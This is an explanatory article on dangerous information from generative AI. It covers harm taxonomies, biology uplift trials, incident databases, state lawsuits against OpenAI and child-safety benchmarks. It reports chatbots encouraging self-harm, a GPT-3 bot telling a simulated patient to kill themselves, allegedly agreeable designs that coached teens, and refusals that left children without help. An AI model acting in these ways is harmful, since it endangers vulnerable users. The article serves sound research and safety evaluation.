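# Dangerous information from generative AI: the harm, the uplift debate and the safeguards

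## What counts as dangerous information in the 2021 and 2023 taxonomies

Dangerous information is information that makes it easier to cause serious harm to others or to oneself. Examples include instructions for building a weapon, details of an unrepaired flaw in a computer system, and descriptions of self-harm methods. Such material circulated in libraries and on websites long before generative AI, which refers to systems that produce new text, images, audio or video in response to a prompt. A chatbot changes how people reach it by letting them ask in ordinary words, get an answer fitted to their question, and then ask about whatever is still unclear.

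People disagree about how much this matters. A good deal of hazardous knowledge is already public, so much of the debate is about marginal risk, the risk a model adds beyond that posed by existing sources and tools. Much of this knowledge is also dual-use, meaning it has both legitimate and harmful uses. A toxicologist and a poisoner, for example, may need the same fact. Measuring or preventing a harm requires first deciding what it includes. Two influential attempts to define this harm came from the AI company DeepMind (Google DeepMind since 2023), in papers by overlapping teams led by the researcher Laura Weidinger.

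### How a model comes to hold hazardous knowledge

A language model is a program that predicts likely continuations of a text. It learns to do this from a very large body of writing, much of it collected from the web, which includes hazardous material even if nobody intends it. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers rather than storing documents, but the model can still reproduce some passages word for word. Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2021), in *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models*, cite an estimate that at least 0.1 per cent of the samples drawn from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, consisted of text copied verbatim from its training data, and they note that larger models memorise more. They also cite a test of a question-answering model whose score fell from 44.7 to 22.0 when the experimenters removed every question it could have answered by copying from its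 training set. Lee Luda, a chatbot released by the company ScatterLab, disclosed names, addresses and bank account numbers from its training data. A model could reproduce a hazardous passage in the same way.

A second route is inference, where a model may combine individually harmless facts from many documents into a conclusion that no single source contains. The 2021 paper illustrates this with an invented exchange in which a user asks about NASA's biggest security weakness and the model gives a true, classified answer that it inferred from a mass of documents. Weidinger and colleagues treated this as something future models might do.

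Many chatbots can also search the web while they compose an answer. The model can then summarise hazardous material from a page the system finds, or adapt it to the question, even if that material was not in its training data.

### Information hazards in the 2021 taxonomy

The first DeepMind team worked from autumn 2020 to summer 2021, before ChatGPT was released. It sorted 21 risks into six areas: discrimination, exclusion and toxicity; information hazards; misinformation harms; malicious uses; human-computer interaction harms; and automation, access and environmental harms. It labeled each risk "observed" if cases were already documented, or "anticipated" if its likelihood still needed study.

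The term "information hazard" comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. It means a risk that arises from spreading true information that, in the wording Weidinger and colleagues quote, "may cause harm or enable some agent to cause harm". The taxonomy puts false statements in a separate area, however harmful they are. True information can be hazardous even if neither the designer nor the user meant harm or made a mistake. For example, revealing a trade secret can damage a business, and revealing a diagnosis can distress a patient.

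Two of the three entries in this area concern privacy. The third covers leaking or correctly inferring sensitive information, and is the forerunner of "dangerous information" in the later paper. Weidinger and colleagues labelled this risk "anticipated" and gave examples with and without a malicious user.

In the case without malice, a person asks a model about ways to end their life. A truthful answer that doesn't mention a helpline is, in the paper's phrase, "correct but poor", and it may be implicated in the person's self-harm. A similar problem arises in another of the paper's examples, where a model correctly infers a severe illness and reveals it to someone who has no support at hand. Hospitals are careful about how they deliver such news. In neonatal intensive care, frail elderly relatives commonly hear only part of the bad news, or only good news, until a support network is in place.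 The same fact can be more or less hazardous depending on who delivers it and with what help.

In the malicious case, a model trained on programmers' discussions could direct an attacker to security flaws that would otherwise be hard to find. GPT-2's training data included discussions from GitHub, a site where programmers share and repair code, and these sometimes describe flaws that nobody has fixed. The paper also gives a political example, in which a user asks which legislators would be most receptive to a bribe and the model reliably infers the answer from their voting records. It acknowledges that disclosure can protect people as well as endanger them, so not every sensitive inference is a hazard.

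The 2021 taxonomy put help with weapons and cyberattacks in a separate area, "Malicious Uses", for people who intentionally use a model to cause harm. Despite its broader title, the entry on this help deals with computer code, either malware or software that might underpin autonomous weapons. It does not cover instruction in biology or chemistry, the 2023 paper's central example.

The truth condition also separates cases that seem to belong together. Weidinger and colleagues describe a trial in which medical practitioners asked a chatbot built on GPT-3 whether a fictitious patient should kill themselves, and the chatbot answered that it thought so. They classified this under misinformation, as poor advice that causes material harm. A factual answer about suicide and a reckless recommendation of it therefore fall in different areas of the taxonomy, even though both may endanger the same person.

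### The 2023 entry

Two years later, Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues (2023), in *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems*, merged earlier lists of harms into one that also covered images, audio and video. They needed it to classify existing safety tests and did not offer it as a new theory of harm. Its "Information & Safety Harms" area contains only privacy infringement and "dissemination of dangerous information". The latter covers "hazardous or sensitive information that could pose a security threat", whether a model leaks it, generates it or reaches it by "correctly inferring" it.

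The example is a model that generates information on how to create a novel biohazard. Weidinger and colleagues marked it as hypothetical, whereas they marked their example of a privacy leak as a real event.

| | 2021 taxonomy | 2023 taxonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Area | Information Hazards | Information & Safety Harms |
| What the model does | Leaks or correctly infers | Leaks, generates or correctly infers |
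| Kind of information | True and sensitive | Hazardous or sensitive, with a possible security threat |
| Main examples | Answer to a suicidal user; unfixed software flaws | Creation of a novel biohazard |
| Status | Anticipated | Hypothetical example |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | Under Malicious Uses, as help with code | Under Malicious Use, as "Security threats" |
| Self-harm | In this entry; bad advice under misinformation | Under persuasion and manipulation |

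The addition of "generating" broadens the 2023 category. The 2021 area covered information that is present in the training data or that a model can infer from it. The 2023 wording more easily covers a newly composed procedure and, arguably, instructions that contain errors but still help. Only the phrase "correctly inferring" still requires the information to be true. The closing words narrow the category to information that could threaten security.

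### Self-harm and malicious use at the boundary

The term "security threat" suits a weapon or an intrusion into a government network, but it is an awkward description of one person's danger to themselves. Weidinger and colleagues' 2023 paper does include a case, which it marks as real, of an AI assistant persuading someone to harm themselves. But it places the case under "Persuasion and manipulation", which concerns systems that exploit trust or push people into acting against their will.

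That placement works for the case they had in mind, but not for the suicidal user in the 2021 paper, who already has the intention and asks for facts. Nobody has persuaded this user, and the answer is not a security threat in the usual sense, so neither entry covers it. There is a practical argument for keeping self-harm separate, since a person in crisis needs support and a would-be attacker needs to be stopped. That justifies different responses, but in both cases a model has supplied information that makes serious harm easier. A definition that names harm to oneself alongside harm to others includes both cases, while the 2023 wording does not.

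Dangerous information is harder to separate from malicious use. In the 2023 list, "security threats" means facilitating cyberattacks, weapon development and security breaches. A chatbot would probably have to disseminate dangerous information to facilitate weapon development.

Suppose someone asks a model whether a hospital's record system has a flaw that the manufacturer has not yet repaired, and the model correctly describes one. The answer may help the hospital's own engineer get the flaw repaired, but the same answer would assist a crime if the user were planning to break in. A reader who classifies by content will call the answer dangerous information in both cases, while one who classifies by the user's intent will call it a security threat under malicious use in the second case and may see no harm in the first.

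Each method suits different evidence. Someone testing a model has its output but usually no real user, so it makes sense to grade content. An investigator with a record of an actual attack may know a lot about intent. Totals that combine figures from both kinds of source can be misleading, because a single event can count under either heading or both.

### Where later taxonomies put the harm

Later work has not settled on where to place dangerous information. In *The AI Risk Repository*, Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2026) collected 1,725 risks from 74 documents, of which the 2021 DeepMind paper was the most cited. They started with a 2022 version of the DeepMind taxonomy and revised it until it could accommodate those risks. The resulting taxonomy has seven domains and 24 subdomains, but no separate category for dangerous information.

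Going by their descriptions, four subdomains each cover part of dangerous information. "Exposure to toxic content" includes hazardous advice, and the privacy subdomain covers leaked or inferred sensitive information. A subdomain on cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm covers people who exploit a model's specialist knowledge, and another, on dangerous capabilities, includes step-by-step guidance on making weapons. Slattery and colleagues assigned each risk to the single subdomain that fitted best, so their published percentages do not give a total for dangerous information. For instance, the weapons subdomain appears in 60 per cent of the documents, but it also includes armed drones, which have little to do with the information a chatbot provides.

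The repository partly addresses the hospital problem with a causal classification, separate from the domains, that records whether a human or an AI system caused the risk, whether the outcome was intentional, and whether the risk arose before or after release. In principle, a coder could use it to record the content of an answer separately from the intent behind it. But "Malicious actors & misuse" is still one of the seven domains, so a risk's domain still depends partly on intent.

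*Not My Voice!* (Hutiri, Papakyriakopoulos and Xiang, 2024) presents a taxonomy of harms from speech generators, systems that synthesise human voices, that starts from the people affected. The researchers studied 35 reported incidents and asked whether each affected party was the subject of the AI system, interacted with it, suffered because of it, or was excluded from it. Dangerous information was not among the harm types they found in these incidents, but they added a type for people who "receive dangerous or false information" from a system when they compared their scheme with the 2023 DeepMind list.

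This puts true and false information in the same category, which the 2021 taxonomy had ruled out. It also reverses an earlier decision by treating the person who talks to the system as the one harmed. That fits self-harm well, but it is a poor fit for weapons because the victims of an attack may never have used the system. In the terms of Hutiri and colleagues, such victims would "suffer due to" the AI without interacting with it.

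### Three layers of evaluation

Hutiri and colleagues also class the receipt of dangerous information as "testable", meaning that evaluators can measure it by examining a model's output. This seems right for the receipt itself, but whether harm follows is a separate question. That question is the main concern of the 2023 DeepMind paper, which divides evaluation into three layers.

The first layer, capability, covers what the system and its technical parts can do in isolation. An evaluator might check whether a model can output harmful biological information. The second layer is human interaction. Weidinger and colleagues suggest estimating how likely people are to assemble a dangerous compound unintentionally while following a model's instructions, for instance when using it as a laboratory assistant. An evaluator could also measure how much friction people meet when they try to use a dangerous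 capability maliciously. The third layer, systemic impact, concerns wider society, and the suggested evaluation is to model how a novel biohazard created with such information might spread. Weidinger and colleagues offer these examples only as illustrations, and none concerns self-harm.

Their central claim is that capability tests are necessary but cannot establish harm by themselves. Whether a capability leads to harm depends on who uses the system, for what purpose and in what circumstances. An expert may learn nothing new from an alarming answer, and a beginner may be unable to act on it. Conversely, a test of technical knowledge might not flag the bare facts in the suicide example, even though they could be dangerous to the person who asked.

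In October 2023 there was little evidence of any of these kinds. Weidinger and colleagues gathered every evaluation known to them and their reviewers up to the 10th of that month, counting only those already applied to a generative system. They found 83 for representation harms such as stereotyping. Information and safety harms were among the three areas with the greatest shortages. Across all areas, three quarters of the evaluations dealt with text. Tests of human interaction or systemic impact were rare, so most of the field was still measuring what models could produce and had barely begun to measure what people could do with the output. Weidinger and colleagues did not assume that their survey was complete, but a few missed studies would hardly have changed these findings.

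## Controlled studies of what a model adds to freely available information

Much hazardous information is already public, and a common objection to worries about chatbots is that a model adds nothing by repeating it. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) argues in reply that finding a fact is only part of the work. The internet is full of contradictory material, and a website can't help someone who gets stuck halfway through an unfamiliar procedure. A model can find and combine sources, fit the answer to the user's circumstances, and suggest why an attempt failed.

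The two sides disagree about uplift, which is how much better a person does a task with a model than with the sources they would otherwise use. Researchers can measure it by setting two groups the same task and giving one the internet and the other the internet plus a model. Most published trials concern biology, but RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* describes a similar trial with 157 participants.

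### Marginal risk

The size of a danger depends on more than uplift. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues did much to shape the current debate by asking about the marginal risk of open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter. According to *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024), some of the same researchers had recommended this approach in an earlier policy brief.

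Their framework has six steps, which they adapted from computer security. An analyst first names the threat, including who might attack and with what resources, and then describes the risk and the defences that exist without the model. After that comes evidence of what the model adds. The analyst also considers how easily new defences could deal with the addition, and sets out the assumptions and uncertainties behind the whole assessment. A simple formula captures the central comparison:

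marginal risk = attempts × (chance of success with the model − chance of success without it) × severity

Suppose, with invented numbers, that ten people attempt an attack. Each has a 1 per cent chance of succeeding with the internet alone and a 3 per cent chance with a model, and each successful attack injures 500 people. The model raises the expected number of injuries from 50 to 150, so the marginal risk is 100 injuries (10 × 0.02 × 500).

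This version assumes the model does not change the number of attempts. If the model also encouraged five more people to try, the expected total would be 225 and the marginal risk 175. An uplift trial can estimate only the term in brackets, and only for the task and the people it tests.

### Planning studies and small laboratory pilots

The first studies dealt with information and planning. In a 2023 classroom exercise led by Emily Soice, students without scientific training used chatbots to find dual-use information, but the exercise had no comparison group. Two controlled studies followed. OpenAI tested 100 people and found at most a mild benefit from GPT-4, which could have been chance. RAND found no significant difference between attack plans that teams wrote with and without a model. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) recounts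 all three as background to later work.

Newer models helped more in a trial by Anthropic, which gave people up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, using either the internet alone or the internet plus Claude models without safeguards. Biodefence experts graded the plans. Participants with Claude 4 models, released in 2025, scored much higher and made substantially fewer critical errors.

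Someone who has never worked in a laboratory may fail even with a sound plan, because much laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, practical skill that people learn by doing and that is hard to pass on in writing. Anthropic's 2024 laboratory pilot had eight participants and found no sign of uplift. All of them, including those with only the internet, did surprisingly well at the basic procedures, which left little room for a model to help.

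*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) tested ten employees of the US Los Alamos National Laboratory who had no laboratory experience. Three of the five with access to OpenAI's o1 model finished a common bacterial task at the first attempt, compared with one of the five without it. If the model made no difference, a lead at least this large would still occur by chance about one time in four. Staff also helped participants who got stuck. While the researchers were preparing the study, a version of ChatGPT that handled video and sound frequently gave volunteers instructions to press a red button that the equipment did not have.

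### The Active Site trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger trial by Active Site, a research group in Cambridge, Massachusetts. The researchers recruited 153 novices. Half came from biological subjects, but none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. The researchers randomly assigned 76 participants to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus leading mid-2025 models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models ran without safety classifiers, which are separate models that block requests or answers they classify as dangerous.

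The participants worked for eight weeks on five tasks that together modelled the production of a virus from a known genetic sequence. They received objectives but no instructions, and had to choose their own materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

The main outcome was completion of the three central tasks. Four people with models completed all three (5.2 per cent), compared with five without (6.6 per cent). The risk ratio, which is the first rate divided by the second, was 0.79, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with models cutting the success rate to about a quarter or more than doubling it.

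Nine completions are too few to separate these possibilities. Two more successes in the model group would have put it ahead, at 7.8 per cent. Hong and colleagues had sized their trial on the assumption that 18.8 per cent would finish without models and 40.4 per cent with them. With so few people finishing, they had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The result does count against a very large effect, as the group also concludes in Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*

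Partial progress is more informative. A larger share of the model group reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked, and these participants finished a cell-culture task about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues then pooled the five tasks and estimated that access to models multiplied success at a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. (The upper limit matches that of the main result by coincidence.) They added this analysis because so few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the preregistered outcome. Some benefit seems more likely than none, but the interval allows for no benefit or a small loss.

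### The reanalysis of participants' notebooks

Some readers thought the low completion rates confirmed that a lack of tacit knowledge stops novices, while others thought the models of 2025 were not good enough. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) examined both explanations in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, using chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks. Their reanalysis was a joint project of RAND and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation.

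One task required participants in the model group to choose suitable DNA fragments from a supplied set, choose a way to join them, and then join them at the bench. Only the last step needs manual skill. Of the 77 participants, 60 requested materials and, according to the original analysis, 56 of those requested the right ones. Only 12 succeeded, so the bench work looked like the main obstacle.

But many of the 56 had requested right and wrong fragments together. According to the notebooks, 27 people used a wrong combination in their last attempt, and four more had the right fragments but the wrong method. Of the 29 left with a workable plan, 12 (41 per cent) succeeded.

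The 41 per cent success rate among the 29 people with sound plans is an upper estimate of how often the whole group of 60 could have managed the bench work. People who planned well may also have been more careful at the bench, and nobody knows how the other 31 would have done with a sound plan. The rate for the whole group would be 20 per cent if those 31 had all failed, and would reach 41 per cent only if they had done as well as the 29.

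These results weaken the tacit-knowledge explanation but do not rule it out. Of the 48 people who requested materials and failed, 31 had a plan that could not have worked, however skilled they were, while the other 17 had a workable plan.

Rodriguez and colleagues trace many of the planning errors to bad advice from the models. That fits the original results, in which this was the only task that the model group completed less often than the internet group. The reanalysis doesn't establish how much uplift better advice would bring, because it covered only people with models. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and answer poorly written questions better. A repeat of the trial could therefore find a larger effect, but no one has published one yet.

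### Larger gains at the computer

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, found a much larger effect on tasks that needed no laboratory. The team, from Scale AI and SecureBio, gave 57 novices difficult biology questions and coding tasks, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with the internet alone (95 per cent interval 2.63 to 6.87).

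The novices using models also beat experts on three of the four benchmarks, or standard sets of test questions, with expert scores. The experts had no AI and only 15 to 30 minutes per question, so this result is less impressive than it sounds. Models alone often outscored the novices using them, so the novices were not getting all the help available.

Both this result and Active Site's can be right. The two teams used models of roughly the same generation but measured different things. In a written test, the model's output may be the whole answer, and the user only has to recognise it and copy it down. A laboratory project involves many steps, and a wrong answer or poor technique at any step can ruin the rest. Over eight weeks, the internet group may also have had time to find much of what a model would have told them on the first day. With only nine completions, Active Site could have missed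 a sizeable benefit. Chan and colleagues warn against directly comparing uplift figures from such different kinds of study.

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, has evidence on both protocol writing and laboratory work. In UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models up to October 2025, non-experts with models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible laboratory protocol, with an interval from 2.8 to 7.9. The success rate rises by less than the odds do. If 20 per cent succeeded without a model, 4.7 times the odds would mean about 54 per cent succeeded with one, or 2.7 times the rate. The institute also reports that novices with a model succeeded at hard laboratory tasks, and that those who used it more did better. But it gives no control figures for these laboratory studies, and Hong and colleagues found no clear link between heavier use and success.

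There is less published evidence on 2026 models. In Anthropic's virology uplift trial, participants made an average of 4.3 critical errors with Claude Mythos Preview, compared with 6.6 with the earlier Claude Opus 4.6, and nobody produced a complete protocol, according to an online summary of the company's report, *Section 2*. In its June *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors".

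Other recent tests score the model by itself, without a human user. They include all the new biology tests of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 that Turner (2026) highlights in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, and the test in UK AISI's *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026). In the terms of the 2023 DeepMind paper, these tests measure capability, so they cannot show how much a person would gain.

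### Does tacit knowledge protect?

Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, object that “tacit knowledge” covers skills of very different difficulty. They estimate that a beginner can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision and weeks without it, but that diagnosing a failure no manual describes takes years of experience. They argue that the simplest route to misuse needs only the basic skills, so a would-be attacker's inexperience offers little protection.

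They point to the large numbers of students and amateurs who learn laboratory work. But many of these people have teachers, and a lone attacker might not. Active Site's trial is better evidence for their view because its participants had no instructors. More than half of the internet-only group succeeded at cell culture, which the researchers had expected to be difficult without a mentor. However, very few people in either group completed all three central tasks. Novices may learn individual skills fairly quickly and still struggle to combine them.

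### Novices or experts

The Los Alamos and Active Site trials tested only novices, who may not gain the most. Chan and colleagues suggest that someone with basic university training could benefit more than a complete beginner, because that person can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. Specialists would mainly gain speed, breadth and help with troubleshooting.

The marginal-risk formula helps explain why a small relative gain for experts could matter. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model doubles a novice's chance of success from 0.1 to 0.2 per cent and raises a specialist's from 10 to 12 per cent. The specialist's absolute gain per attempt is 20 times as large, so novices would have to make 20 times as many attempts to create the same marginal risk at equal severity. They might, since there are far more of them. Experts are also worth testing because they can probably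 exploit a better model sooner, in which case a trial of novices would detect the danger late.

### Thresholds and baselines

Researchers have also not agreed on how much uplift should count. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) set a rule in advance for an Amazon study of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) uplift. In the study, 527 non-experts drafted attack plans with web search alone or with a pre-release model, and experts graded the plans. Under their rule, an improvement counted as material only if it was statistically significant, amounted to at least a tenth of the scoring scale, and appeared both when people wrote a plan from scratch and when they revised an existing one.

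Only the radiological plans met this standard. The chemical plans came close on operational measures when people used the model to revise them, so a looser rule might have produced a second positive result. A tenth of the scale is not obviously the right cut-off for every weapon, because a smaller improvement could matter more if the attack would be more severe.

Anthropic instead defines its thresholds by what a model could help someone make. In its June 2026 report, it treated Mythos 5 as capable of assisting with known chemical and biological weapons. It judged that the model fell short of the threshold for novel ones, but said this was much less clear than for earlier models.

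The answer also depends on the baseline. Kapoor and colleagues allow for comparison with older technology, closed models or some other reference point. A developer deciding whether to release a model may reasonably compare it with models already available, since withholding it would achieve little if an attacker could use an equivalent. But a baseline that moves with every release can hide a growing total risk. In the invented attack, the chance of success using the internet alone is 1 per cent. If a developer withholds any model that adds at least two percentage points to the chance with existing models, five successive models that each add one point would all pass. By the end, the chance of success would be 6 per cent, and the expected number of injuries would have risen from 50 to 300.

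Comparing each model with the internet alone avoids this problem, but that baseline is getting harder to maintain because search engines now include AI-written answers. Hong and colleagues used firewalls to block AI tools for their internet group, but four of its 76 members still reported using AI occasionally.

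## Incidents, lawsuits and audits of deployed chatbots

Uplift trials recruit volunteers who mean no harm and are in no danger. Evidence about people who might hurt others or themselves comes from news reports, lawsuits, company disclosures and tests of chatbots, and its reliability varies a lot. Lawsuits contain allegations, and none of the evidence below is a court finding. Company disclosures of misuse are the company's own account. Incident counts and test scores often measure something narrower than the harm itself.

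### What the incident databases record

Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, coded 499 publicly reported incidents. They took the reports from the AI Incident Database and a similar collection, AIAAIC, where people submit and review entries. Two researchers practised on a random tenth of the incidents, coded the rest independently, and discussed every disagreement until they agreed. They gave each incident up to two harm codes. If a report left the outcome unclear, they coded the worst case they could imagine.

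Li and colleagues first combined DeepMind's 2023 taxonomy of harms with another one, but they kept only two of DeepMind's categories, one for misinformation and one for representation and toxicity. Their final list has no category for information and safety harms, so the study gives no share for them. The nearest category is physical harm, which makes up nine of the roughly 800 harm codes they assigned, or about 1 per cent: five for loss of life, two for bodily injury, one for self-harm and one for property damage. These nine codes do not count cases of dangerous information, because they describe what happened to the victim and not whether a model had told anyone how to do it.

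Malicious use was far more common, at 198 incidents, or 40 per cent, but the largest groups of these incidents mostly involved deepfakes, which are fabricated images, video or audio of real people. Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, in *The AI Model Risk Catalog*, found a similar pattern when they had a language model sort 869 incidents involving all kinds of AI. Malicious use made up just over 22 per cent. Fraud and targeted manipulation accounted for 15 percentage points of that, and disinformation, surveillance and large-scale influence for another 7. The only other category of malicious use in the taxonomy they used, which covers cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm, can have contributed a point or two at most.

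Incident reports are too incomplete to show that dangerous information rarely does harm. Li and colleagues warn that the press may over-report sensational or easily understood events, such as deepfake impersonations, and that harms that build up slowly may never produce a distinct event to report. Companies also have little incentive to publish problems they find themselves. Atherton, speaking to TIME about the AI Incident Database, called the world's reporting “a fraction of the lived realities” of people experiencing AI harms, and attributed part of the rise in incidents to greater media scrutiny.

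Dangerous information is probably harder to spot than most harms. A deepfake has to circulate to cause harm, but a conversation about a weapon or a suicide can stay on one person's phone and may become public only if police or relatives read it. The databases also don't record how many similar conversations ended without harm, so they can't be used to calculate a rate of harm.

Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, looked only at incidents involving minors and found more self-harm, which they coded as the main harm to the child in 69 of 1,331 incidents (about 5 per cent). This does not show a rise from the single self-harm code in the earlier study, because the samples differ. Most of the newer sample (1,143 incidents) came from a monitor run by the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation. Li and colleagues had excluded that monitor because it collects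 reports automatically and defines an incident more broadly. The newer sample also includes systems other than chatbots, such as a video app that recommended suicide content to vulnerable teenagers.

The figure of 69 also omits some relevant cases. Jiao and colleagues assigned only one individual harm to each incident. They coded the suicide of a 14-year-old chatbot user as loss of life, and a case in which Amazon's Alexa suggested a dangerous electrical stunt to a child as psychological harm. The Alexa case plainly involved dangerous information, but it can't be identified from the totals.

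### What the lawsuits allege about self-harm

The 14-year-old had talked for months with a chatbot from Character.AI, a service whose bots play characters. Working from press coverage, Jiao and colleagues judged that the main failure was a design that encouraged overreliance or made the bot seem misleadingly human. They listed the lack of any referral to crisis help as a contributing failure. They added that such a relationship can end in harm even if no single message breaks a safety rule. They do not claim to have established what caused the death.

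On 14 October 2026, the attorneys general of Arkansas, Arizona, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate suits against OpenAI. According to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), they allege that the company made ChatGPT agreeable and engaging to win users' trust, and that the chatbot then coached users, including teenagers, to harm themselves and others. Florida had sued OpenAI in June and British Columbia in September, and the company also faces dozens of private suits. Kentucky is suing Character.AI.

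OpenAI replied that it had built “industry-leading age-specific protections” and that no system can be perfect. It cited parental controls, break reminders and model protections suited to a user's age, and said it wanted to work with states on policies for the whole industry. In August it had introduced ChatGPT for Teens, a set of features with stricter safeguards. This is the company's own account, and it does not establish how well the protections work.

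The eight suits rest on consumer protection laws, which the states say OpenAI broke by hurting children and deceiving adults, according to the summary of Associated Press' *Eight U.S. states are suing OpenAI, saying it’s hurting kids* (2026). Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) adds that the states accuse the company of failing to disclose known risks adequately, and that they want changes to ChatGPT, penalties and damages. A state might therefore win on the deception claim without proving that a particular answer caused an injury. Such a ruling would be better evidence about OpenAI's marketing than about how dangerous information affects people.

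### Information, encouragement and the missing referral

Iowa's attorney general, Brenna Bird, accused ChatGPT of “coaching people to commit suicide”. “Coaching” could cover at least three kinds of behaviour: supplying facts that make self-harm easier, encouraging a person to act, and continuing a conversation without directing the person to help.

Only the first of these is dangerous information as defined here. Encouragement can be lethal even when it contains no useful facts, and DeepMind's 2023 taxonomy classifies it as persuasion. A missing referral is an omission, which can occur in an answer that is otherwise accurate or even kind.

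These behaviours have different remedies. Training a model to withhold certain facts won't stop it from agreeing with a user who says that life is pointless. Making it less agreeable may reduce encouragement, but it may still not give the user a phone number to call. The features OpenAI named in its reply mostly concern the user's age and time spent with the product, so it is hard to tell from the reply alone how far they address each behaviour. A reader can usually tell from a full transcript which behaviours occurred, but not from a total number of "self-harm incidents".

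### When the information is already online

A chatbot adds little risk by repeating facts that a determined attacker could find in a library. This argument is a weaker defence when the facts concern self-harm, even though they are also online, because the person asking may be in crisis.

A chatbot answer that saves a suicidal person an hour of searching can matter even if every word of it is public, because the crisis may have passed by the next day, whereas an attacker who meets an obstacle can come back and look elsewhere. A chatbot that simply answers can also replace an intervention. Someone who asks a friend or a doctor alerts another person to the danger, and someone who uses a search engine may see a helpline first. The answer should therefore be compared with what would otherwise have happened to that person that evening, which depends only partly on whether the information was already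 online.

This comparison can also favour the chatbot. Some people would otherwise have told nobody, and a chatbot that lets them talk and urges them to call someone may be the only intervention they get. A curt refusal could send them to a website with no safeguards. Refusing may therefore not be enough when the facts are available elsewhere, though that availability is a poor excuse for supplying them.

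### What it would take to show causation

A death after a long conversation with a chatbot is not enough to show that the chatbot caused it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that ten million people use a chatbot and that 10 in every 100,000 of them would die by suicide in a year anyway. About 1,000 users would die that year even if the chatbot had no effect. If it raised the rate by 5 per cent, 50 more would die, and it might be impossible to tell from the case files which 50 they were. If it lowered the rate by 5 per cent, the 50 people it saved would be even harder to identify, because prevented deaths don't lead to lawsuits.

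Comparing users with non-users would not settle the question either, because people already in distress may be more likely to confide in a chatbot.

To establish whether a chatbot's answer affected what a person did, an investigator would need the complete, timestamped conversation and evidence of what the person already knew, intended and had looked up elsewhere. A fact the person first learned from the model shortly before acting would be much stronger evidence than one they had known for months. Even then, someone would have to judge what the person would have done without the answer.

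The best evidence about effects on the whole population would probably come from testing changes to the product. A trial could not ethically give harmful answers to people at risk, but a company planning to introduce a better crisis response could switch it on for a randomly chosen half of its users first. Independent researchers could then compare how many people in each half contacted a crisis service or needed hospital treatment. Because serious outcomes are rare, the trial would have to be very large. Companies with hundreds of millions of users are among the few organisations that could run one, though linking chats to health records would raise serious privacy problems.

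### Tests with simulated children

Researchers can test a chatbot's answers without waiting for anyone to be harmed, for example by opening an account as a child. Jiao and colleagues cite a 2023 report that My AI, Snapchat's chatbot, discussed age-inappropriate topics with accounts registered to 13-year-olds. This kind of test examines the product a child would use, including any protections tied to the account's age, but a few conversations can't show how often the problem occurs.

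Arif, Borah and Mihalcea (2026), in *The Age of Curiosity Meets the Age of AI*, tested 13 models with a benchmark called KIDBench. They wrote 500 questions that a child aged 7 to 11 might ask, 50 in each of ten categories, based on public posts about children. Another language model scored each answer from 1 to 5 on six qualities, including safe content, age-appropriate language, emotional support and sensible boundaries.

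The models' average scores ranged from 2.74 to 3.31 when nothing in the question suggested that a child was asking. Rewording the questions to sound like a child's raised scores by 0.89 points on average. Telling the models that the user was aged 7 to 11 raised scores by 1.67 points over the original level, and every model then scored above 3.8. The models could evidently give much better answers, but often did so only when the prompt indicated that the user was a child. Reliable information about age is therefore valuable, and a child who borrows a parent's account may get worse answers.

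In the self-harm category, 83.8 per cent of responses had a fault that Arif and colleagues call refusal without adequate guidance, meaning that the models declined to answer but then did too little to help. A test that counted only the dangerous facts released would have passed many of these responses. By the standard of the lawsuits, they avoid supplying information but still fail to direct the child to help.

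A chatbot's referral can also direct a child to the person harming them. Arif and colleagues separately examined 65 responses to questions in which a parent or relative might be causing the harm. About a quarter advised the child to turn to a parent or family member without qualification, and only 30.8 per cent explicitly recommended an adult outside the situation.

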